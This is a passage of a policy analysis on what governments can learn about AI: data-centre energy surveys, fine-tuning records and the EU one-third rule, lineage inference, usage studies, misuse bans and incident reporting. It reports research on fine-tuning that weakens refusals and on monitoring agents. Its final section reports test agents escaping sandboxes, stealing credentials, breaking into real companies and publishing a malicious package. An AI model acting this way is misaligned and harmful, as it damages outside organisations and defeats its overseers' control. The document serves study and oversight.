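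The proposal is open for comment until 26 January 2027, and the notice doesn't say whether companies would have to answer. In April, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey after voluntary trials. EIA began those trials with 196 companies it had identified in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argues that EIA already has the power it needs, citing a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from facilities that use large amounts of energy.

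EIA has reason to go slowly. In 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, then stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. But a voluntary survey would probably not be very useful, because the companies with the most to hide could ignore it.

These rules cover sites of very different sizes. On the assumptions of the earlier example, each accelerator accounts for about 1.05 kilowatts of computing equipment, or 1.26 with cooling and losses:

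| Rule | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Accelerators at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | Data-centre operator | 500 kW of computing equipment | About 480 |
| Proposed Form EIA-872 | Data-centre operator | 1 MW of computing equipment | About 950 |
| US register of large loads | Utility | 50 MW of total demand | About 40,000 |

According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved the measure in the last row, which requires utilities to list their largest customers. The site with 10,000 accelerators would be too small to be listed, although it could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The register suits its purpose of protecting the grid from sudden swings in demand, but it is a poor way to find AI developers.

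Both surveys of data centres collect data from the company that meters the electricity. They could reveal more about AI if they also asked how many accelerators a site holds and how much of its electricity the servers containing them use. The operator has both figures, but none of these rules requires it to give them to the customer who needs them. A cloud operator could include the measured electricity use of the rented machines and the site's PUE on each large bill, so that the developer could report its model's energy use without guessing. Jhaveri and Palat suggest letting cloud companies report on behalf of small developers.

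## Changes made by fine-tuning

Compute and energy figures miss most fine-tuning, because a very small job can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the software company in the imaginary case trains a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 clinical letters of 500 tokens each. This takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula for training compute. One accelerator running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in ten minutes and use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, including cooling. A useful record of fine-tuning therefore has to describe the model as well as the computing.

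The record should begin with the exact version of the base model the fine-tuner started from, because faults pass from a model to its descendants. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, cite evidence that prompts designed to defeat one model's safeguards work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed against unrelated models do. If someone finds such a prompt, a register of base models would show who else needs a warning.

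Fine-tuners should also record the method, the data and the amount of training. A low-compute method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. Some people instead merge two models or edit the weights directly, with little or no training. Whatever the method, the fine-tuner should run the same safety tests on the base model and the new one and report both results, because the other entries predict those results poorly.

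### How much safeguards weaken

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can make them refuse less often, even when the new data are harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents software for measuring and repairing this damage. The software measures the drop in a model's average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests, and the paper cites studies that found such drops in several families of open-weight models. In an exploratory experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a small multilingual model got better at summarising news stories, but its rate of harmful answers in Korean rose by 4.5 percentage points. *DataShield* (2026) offers the explanation that fine-tuned models can still recognise a harmful request but have become more willing to comply with requests in general.

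In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform pattern. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, such as school maths problems and yes/no reading questions, using four LoRA settings for each model and dataset. After each of five epochs, or passes through the training data, they asked the model 1,840 harmful questions. Most models gave more harmful answers after the first epoch or two and then improved. By the last epoch, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which had given many harmful answers at the start, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average.

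A model can be at its worst after an epoch or two of fine-tuning and recover later, so the record should include the number of epochs, and the test must be on the version people will use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues expect that to be the last version in most cases, because it usually does its task best.

The study also shows how a safety test can go wrong. Training on multiple-choice questions taught some models to answer almost everything with a single letter. Replying "B" to a request for help with a crime gives no help, but Llama Guard, an automatic judge from Meta, marked many such replies as unsafe. Another automatic judge, which checks whether a model complies rather than whether its answer is harmful, gave different results for the same models. Safety scores from before and after fine-tuning therefore mean little unless the fine-tuner reports which questions and which judge were used.

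Fine-tuning for the same purpose can also make one model safer and another less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their base models. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. A regulator who knew only that a company had adapted a model for medicine couldn't tell whether it had become safer or less safe.

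### Who can see the change

Visibility depends mostly on where the fine-tuning takes place.

| | Developer's fine-tuning service | Rented accelerators | Fine-tuner's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer and fine-tuner know it | Only the fine-tuner knows it | Only the fine-tuner knows it |
| Training data | Developer receives the file | Only the fine-tuner sees them | Only the fine-tuner sees them |
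| Amount of training | Developer has exact logs | Cloud operator has accelerator-hours | Only the fine-tuner knows it |
| Safety before and after | Developer can test both models | Only the fine-tuner can test | Only the fine-tuner can test |

Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the weights. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes how a developer could use this access to have an AI agent examine the training file, the base model and the new model and give a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent is told to check, among other things, whether the new model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether bad behaviour in one subject has spread to others.

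The developer has to test the new model as well as screen the file. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety and still pass every filter for toxic content. The service also reduces privacy, because the software company would have to hand its clinical letters to the developer. Companies with the most sensitive data therefore have a good reason to fine-tune somewhere else.

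On rented accelerators, telemetry might show that the ten-minute job was training, but not which model the customer loaded. Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage and repair it. This holds in all three settings, although on a fine-tuning service the developer can do both just as well.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train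 the original model.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes, including the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, they also take on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

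If the developer trained the 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a million times the compute of the software company's ten-minute job. To reach it, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take its one accelerator 19 years.

But small fine-tuning jobs can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites several studies in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Training on 100 examples of 500 tokens each for ten epochs would take the same accelerator one minute. Direct edits to the weights may involve no training compute, so they would fall below any FLOP threshold.

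Another exploratory experiment in *Lost in Refusal* suggests why the amount of change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. The experiment isolated the change in a small multilingual model's weights after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Applied in full, this change raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points in one run. At a quarter of its strength, it still raised the rate by 4.0 points on average over three runs, with no detectable loss of skill at the task. Two random changes of the same size as the full one each moved the rate by only 0.3 points, one up and one down. The harmless training had pushed the weights in a direction that weakened the model's safeguards, while the random changes had not. An automatic judge produced these rates, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

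The Commission designed the threshold to decide who takes on a provider's duties. These include a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, which suit someone who trained on a huge amount of data. The Commission admits that few modifications may cross the threshold at present and calls the rule forward-looking. The threshold works reasonably well for deciding who takes on those duties, but it leaves regulators with almost no information about fine-tuning.

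The guidelines leave some room for smaller changes to make a modifier a provider, because they call the one-third figure "indicative" and allow for case-by-case judgement. The European Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. The Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, since it says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding on the courts.

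*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, examines a different approach, which is to judge a modified model by how its behaviour has changed. The change can be measured directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions, or estimated from proxies such as the compute and data used to make it. Direct measurement fits the evidence on safeguards much better, but a fine-tuner can calculate its compute in advance and learns how the behaviour has changed only afterwards. That predictability is valuable for a duty as heavy as a provider's, so a change in test results would be better suited to triggering a short report.

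### Whom to regulate, and the burden on small fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, one of which is for governments to regulate fine-tuners directly. Governments could, for example, require those who make the riskiest changes to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on those who can observe the change, but they range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world.

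Governments could instead require the original developers to limit what others can do to their models. This suits a fine-tuning service, where the developer can turn down a job, but works badly for open weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that defences meant to survive further training largely failed.

The remaining option is to add no new rules for fine-tuners, relying instead on voluntary guidance and clarifying how existing liability law applies to them. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including some requirements on fine-tuning in any law for the original developers. They would add targeted duties for fine-tuners only where fine-tuners can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Waiting makes sense for expensive duties such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It is less convincing for reporting, because a government with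 no records of fine-tuning would find it hard to tell when fine-tuners could raise risk that far.

A report need not be burdensome to produce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a "safety card" that travels with a model. It would extend the model card, the description that developers publish with a model on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The researchers examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. That share may be too high, because the researchers searched for keywords that included everyday words such as "capabilities" and "availability". The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

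The safety card would list a model's base model and version, any merging, and any other models whose output helped to train it. It would also describe how the developer taught the model to refuse, how the model responded to harmful requests (including rephrased ones and ones framed as fiction), and what had not been tested. Each card would apply to only one release. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to test it again and update or replace the card. They could link to the base model's card but not copy it.

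A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model in ten minutes would find the full template far more work than the fine-tuning. It covers the number of people who tried to break the model, their success rate, and the model's behaviour on medical, legal, self-harm and child-safety questions. Chae and colleagues respond to the general objection about burden by arguing that model cards have technically capable readers, and that weak voluntary disclosure may invite stricter regulation. Neither point helps a person who has to fill in the card alone. Their suggested minimum after any fine-tuning, a spot check of the main safety scenarios, is more realistic.

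Such a check takes little computing power. If the software company put the 1,840 questions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used to both the base model and its own version, and an automatic judge of the same size read all the 300-token answers, the check would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 15% of the compute for the fine-tuning. Choosing good tests and noticing the judge's mistakes are harder, and a small firm may have nobody who can do either. Small fine-tuners should therefore have a short form with the base model, method, number of examples, epochs and scores from one standard test that runs automatically. The original developer could publish the base model's score once, for everyone to use.

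### Checking a model's ancestry

A fine-tuner may name the wrong base model by mistake, or hide the right one to escape the terms of its licence. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model, but Ogawa and colleagues note that this is optional and that the site cannot verify what uploaders enter. Researchers have begun to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself, a technique known as lineage inference.

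*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a child model descends from its supposed parent. The method subtracts one model's weights from the other's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, and builds a third model from the difference. It puts the same questions to all three models and converts their answers into lists of numbers. A small trained network then checks whether the child's knowledge and the recorded changes together match the parent's knowledge closely enough to accept the pair as related.

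Ogawa and colleagues' method needs only the probability that a model assigns to a given text, not the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit much of this effect. If one model has learned mathematics and another has learned both mathematics and translation, the second was probably fine-tuned from the first, because it has the extra subject. The method compares every pair of models this way and picks the family tree that fits best.

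| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, from weights | Llama 3.1 8B family | Recognised 97% of related pairs and wrongly linked 2% of unrelated ones |
| Shang and colleagues, from weights | Qwen 2.5 1.5B family | Recognised 99% and wrongly linked 1% |
| Ogawa and colleagues, from probabilities | 25 family trees, using the original training examples | Named the correct parent 74% of the time |
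| Ogawa and colleagues, from probabilities | The same trees, using similar examples that the models had not trained on | Named the correct parent 56% of the time |

Random guessing would name the correct parent about 17% of the time in most of those trees. The 56% is the more realistic figure for an outsider, who rarely has the training data. It may still be optimistic, because the researchers knew every subject the models had trained on and had every model in each family. When they compared weights directly, as a reference, they recovered every family link, but not which model in each pair was the parent. Anyone who has the weights should therefore compare them directly.

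The method based on weights is better for checking a claimed parent than for searching for an unknown one. If a site compared an unlabelled model with 100 possible parents at a 2% error rate, it could expect about two false matches. Someone can also hide a model's origin by training a fresh model to imitate its answers (distillation). In Shang and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, detection fell to 76% for a good imitation and 36% for a poor one. Deleting a large share of a language model's weights also hides its origin but badly damages the model. Neither method can detect whether fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, so lineage inference can confirm only one line of the record.

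### Hosting sites as the reporting point

A site that hosts models could collect all of these records in one place. Even small models can have many adapted versions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 models on Hugging Face whose tags name one of just four small base models. Uploaders had adapted them for purposes ranging from coding to cybersecurity, and some had deliberately removed the models' refusals.

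The hosting site has the weights, so it could check the named base model and run a standard safety test on every upload. It could also test each base model once and reuse the score for all models derived from it. Small fine-tuners would then have little to do, and every model would be tested with the same questions and judge. The privacy risk is low because the uploader has already made the model public. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites verify model cards and give better-documented models more prominence. A site could begin with its most-downloaded models to limit the cost.

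The site has no duty to do any of this. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the company that runs the repository. Hosting companies also want uploading to be easy, and a strict site might lose users to a lenient one. Chae and colleagues would let sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Removal may be right for the worst cases, but if a removed model moves to an obscure site, it also drops out of the records. For other models, it may be better to publish the test score and keep the model listed.

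The largest gap is that a hosting site can record only the models people choose to publish. The software company in the imaginary case would probably never upload its medical model, since the model is its product and may have memorised parts of patients' letters. The clinics it sells to are in a better position to ask for the record. They could refuse to buy the software unless the company provides the name of the base model and the test scores from before and after fine-tuning.

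## How AI models are used

Once the clinics in the imaginary case have bought their software, someone can start measuring how staff use it. The important measures of a model's use are volume (how much people use it), purpose (what they use it for) and misuse (how often they use it to do harm). A company can work out volume from its bills, but a person or a program has to read the conversations to learn their purpose. Misuse is harder still to measure because it depends on what the user intends. For example, a request to polish a pitch to a newspaper editor looks the same whether the journalist sending it is real or invented. Use by a developer's own staff and agents counts towards its research compute.

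### One request, four routes

If a nurse pastes a referral letter into an AI developer's own app to get a summary, the developer can log her account, the time, the model, the number of tokens and the whole conversation, but it doesn't learn whether she corrected the summary before filing it. In the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. It had begun surveying users in April.

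The software company may instead send the letter through the developer's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer still receives the text, but the account belongs to the software company. To the developer, forty clinics with 600 nurses look like one busy customer, and only the software company can tell them apart.

Some cloud operators run other companies' models in their own data centres and sell access to them. The operator then has the customer's account and token counts, and the text passes through its machines. What the developer learns depends on its contract with the operator. It presumably gets a sales total, since its income depends on one, but it may learn nothing about the customers.

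If the clinics run an open-weight model on their own machine, no other company handles the request at all.

| | Developer's app | Developer's API | Cloud reseller | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Developer | Developer | Cloud operator | Clinics |
| Text of the request | Developer | Developer and software company | Cloud operator and software company | Clinics |
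| Which nurse asked | Developer | Software company or clinic | Software company or clinic | Clinics |
| What she did with the answer | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic | Clinics |

### What zero data retention removes

Under a zero data retention contract, the log that Dean and Larsen propose would omit only the transcript. The model's host would still have the account, token count and GPU-hours, so it could measure volume as accurately as before.

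Most information about purpose would be lost, and token counts give only weak hints. A request with 100,000 tokens in and 300 out is probably a question about a long document, but the document could be a novel or a patient's file. Suppose 30% of a developer's traffic comes under these contracts, and legal work makes up 10% of the rest. Legal work could then be anywhere from 7% to 37% of all traffic. The hidden traffic may well differ from the visible traffic, because customers with confidential work have the most reason to ask for such a contract.

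Dean and Larsen's scheme still allows monitoring programs to read these conversations for signs of misuse, though the log wouldn't keep the monitor's transcript either. The host could count its monitor's alarms, but nobody could check later whether they were right.

### Analysing conversations in bulk

When a developer does keep the text, it has far too many conversations for people to read, and users wouldn't want strangers reading them. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to get around both problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

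1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Claude reads each one and answers questions that a researcher wrote in advance, such as "what task is the user working on?" Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details. For the nurse, the answer might be "summarising a hospital referral letter".
3. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
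4. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description. A further model checks the description for personal information.

Researchers see only the descriptions and the size of each cluster. If a question is multiple-choice, the tool skips the clustering and counts the answers. *Clio* (2024) put the computing cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

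The method is much better at showing common uses than misuse. With a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a topic needs at least one conversation in 5,000 to get its own cluster. If 30 conversations in the sample were about planning the same kind of fraud, the tool would drop them or merge them into a broader group. Raising the minimum protects privacy better but hides more of the rare behaviour.

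The descriptions can also be exaggerated. Anthropic warns researchers that Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one, even if the conversation is ordinary, and that a cluster of legal questions may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". If 0.1% of 250,000 conversations involved real misuse, and Claude flagged all of those plus 1% of the others, it would count about 2,750 cases instead of 250. Anthropic strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how often harm occurs. To measure frequency, it suggests fixed categories with a "nothing notable" option.

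Even for harmless topics, the tool's results contain some error. When Anthropic first tested it, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. The tool also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, cover several topics. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so small differences in cluster size mean little.

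### What the large studies found, and whom they left out

Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai in its January Economic Index report, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. In just over half of conversations, people worked with Claude to learn, get feedback or refine a task. API traffic was mostly automated. According to PPC Land, the March report used a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API from one week in February, and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users.

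Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR posed their own questions and each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, though the results rely on Claude's guesses of how long a task would have taken without AI.

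None of the three samples included business accounts or API customers, and METR's came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The nurse would appear in the Stanford study if she used a personal account, but not if her clinic's software sent the request. The finding on consequential work therefore mostly leaves out companies that build AI into medical or financial products. The larger Economic Index studies include the API that Anthropic sells directly, but not access through cloud resellers.

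Anthropic could review the pilot researchers' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that would help people break its rules. But Anthropic chose the partners, drew the samples and ran the tool, and no outside researcher saw the Claude conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations with more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results entirely because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading categories.

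OpenAI studied ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets that work beside others by sorting use into occupations:

| Service | Period | Computing and maths | Education | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | Jan–Sept 2024 | 6.5% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | 36.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
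| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | 36.0% | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | 51.7% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| OpenRouter | May–Nov 2025 | 58.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The figures are only roughly comparable. Stein estimated ChatGPT's figures from a chart, and Microsoft's method spread general activities across many occupations, which probably explains some of Copilot's low share for computing. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers, counts tokens rather than conversations. If 90 people each have a 1,000-token chat and 10 others each run a 100,000-token coding session, coding is 10% of conversations and 92% of tokens. A regulator who wants to compare companies would have to set the same categories and unit for all of them.

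Geography leaves another gap. ChatGPT and Claude.ai aren't available in China, and Stein found little evidence on how people use Chinese services.

OpenRouter also comes closest to a usage study for open-weight models, because it can send requests to both open-weight and closed models. Roleplay, which gets little attention in reports about work, made up 17% of its tokens. But the comparison doesn't separate open-weight models from the rest, and OpenRouter has data only on requests sent through it. Hugging Face counts downloads, but these don't measure use, because someone may download a model once and run it for a year, or download it daily for automated tests. Surveys could reach people who run models on their own machines, though Stein notes that surveys often fail to distinguish chatbots from agents.

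### Measuring agents from public records

Outsiders can sometimes study how AI is used without a developer's logs. AI agents act through tools such as web browsers, calendars and payment services, and many programmers publish the software that connects agents to these tools. Most of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Claude sorted the tools by purpose and by whether they let an agent read, analyse or act. Fourteen human experts agreed with Claude's read, analyse or act labels 81% of the time.

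Stein used download counts as a sign of popularity. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which interested the UK's financial authorities. Public records can also give early notice of new abilities. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same ability to their own products.

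Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, and downloads don't directly measure use. Setting up a coding agent on a new machine may trigger a download each time, while the connectors built into Claude.ai trigger none. The figures also assume that whoever installs a server uses every tool on it. They are a poor measure of how much servers are used, but they show quite well which abilities programmers are giving to agents. They may become less informative, because half of downloads are now for general-purpose tools such as web browsers, which reveal almost nothing about the task. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents start to build their own tools.

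### What a provider sees of misuse

Developers that host their own models report misuse mainly through counts of enforcement actions and accounts of particular cases. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Misuse is very unlikely to have grown nearly eightfold in half a year. Better detection, one person opening thousands of accounts, or a stricter rule could each produce such a jump. The total also includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, which may involve no harm. About 11% of appeals succeeded (42,000 of 398,000), but most banned users didn't appeal, so the rate of mistaken bans is unknown.

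In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. OpenAI mostly didn't see them creating the campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Russian operators appeared to control a research centre in Latin America whose local staff, apparently unaware of the connection, wrote much of its output themselves.

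One of the progress reports described posing as a Peruvian education authority to get schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place, a Polish site picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Because all of this happened outside OpenAI's servers and the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, OpenAI's investigators had to look for evidence in the press.

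OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact, the highest it has given. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) lists some of the outside evidence, including an official denial from the Bolivian government after a fake recording about cuts to the water supply. The Iranian operators, by contrast, used ChatGPT for much of their writing. They polished articles and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, but only the outlets know how many people read them.

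OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Any country breakdown of ChatGPT use would have placed them outside Russia.

These campaigns were discovered because the operators used a hosted model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no account for the developer to ban. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer's misuse figures would not include such an attack.

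### Asking for more without exposing users

The company that hosts a model can measure its use most reliably. The host is the developer for its own app and API, and the cloud operator for models it resells. Each should report tokens and active accounts by model. Only the host should count a request, so that nobody counts resold use twice. Hosts can collect these figures even under zero data retention, and the figures don't reveal what anyone wrote. There is no good source for self-hosted models, so a regulator would have to rely on surveys.

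The host sees the most text from which to judge what a model is used for, but a deployer knows its own business better. The software company knows, without analysing its traffic, that it sells medical paperwork. Each year, large API customers, especially those with zero data retention, could pick their uses from a short list and estimate the share of each. This would be less detailed than clustering, but it would cover the business use that published studies often miss.

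Hosts are also best placed to detect attempted misuse, as long as they are allowed to link conversations to accounts. Privacy-preserving analysis removes that link, so Anthropic runs a separate version of its tool for safety work, with results that a small number of authorised staff can trace to individual accounts. Hosts should report bans by reason and say when their detection methods changed. Evidence of what the misuse achieved has to come from deployers, social networks and newspapers.

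Even aggregated figures carry some privacy risk. In tests on their own copy of Anthropic's tool with invented medical chats, Annamalai and colleagues recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in the pilot's real results and found nobody. The two findings are compatible because the Imperial team worked from published results, while Annamalai and colleagues assumed an attacker who could also influence what went into the analysis, an attack Anthropic considers impractical. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that such fixes will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which at least one other system offers.

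The privacy risk grows with the detail a regulator requests. If 250,000 conversations are split by 100 purposes and 50 US states, the average group has 50 conversations, so many groups would fall below a minimum publishable size of 50. Publishing those groups would expose people, and suppressing them would leave much of the table blank. A regulator interested in a rare misuse in one place would do better to investigate particular accounts, with a legal basis for reading them, than to demand finer statistics about everyone.

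## Incidents during training and testing

Figures on use leave out a developer's own tests, which can also harm outsiders. To test what a new model can do, developers run it as an agent on long tasks, with little supervision and often without the released version's safeguards. In 2026 several of these agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Incidents with systems already in service are a separate matter because the deployer usually sees the harm first.

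### What counts as a control incident

The US government settled on a vocabulary for such events on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect computer networks. Their guidance is voluntary and uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI".

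Under the guidance, a control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company. An attacker's instructions also count as instructions, so if a hacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies don't regard that action as the primary cause of a control incident.

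A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without hacking anything.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The two can be hard to distinguish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search through transcripts of recent tests, which found that models had exploited several mistakes in the set-up of their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) but had not compromised any outside system. The agencies list the exploitation of a misconfiguration among their examples of control incidents,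 but a developer might call these events near-misses because no outsider was harmed.

The guidance's ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For detection, the agencies advise companies to monitor agents for unexpected activity, test and secure the monitors themselves, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. They also tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance advises companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause, write a report and strengthen their controls before the agents resume work. Companies should then coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance also covers how to report incidents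 and near-misses to the three agencies.

### Who noticed, and how long disclosure took

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. The models were taking CyberGym, a test of how well models find new vulnerabilities. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

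Hugging Face could examine the break-in on its own servers, but OpenAI had the record of what the models were trying to do and how they got out. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, knew that the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between them.

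In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these systems was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials it stole from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

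Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, so an outsider caught part of one incident. But detecting a malicious package doesn't show that it came from an AI company's test.

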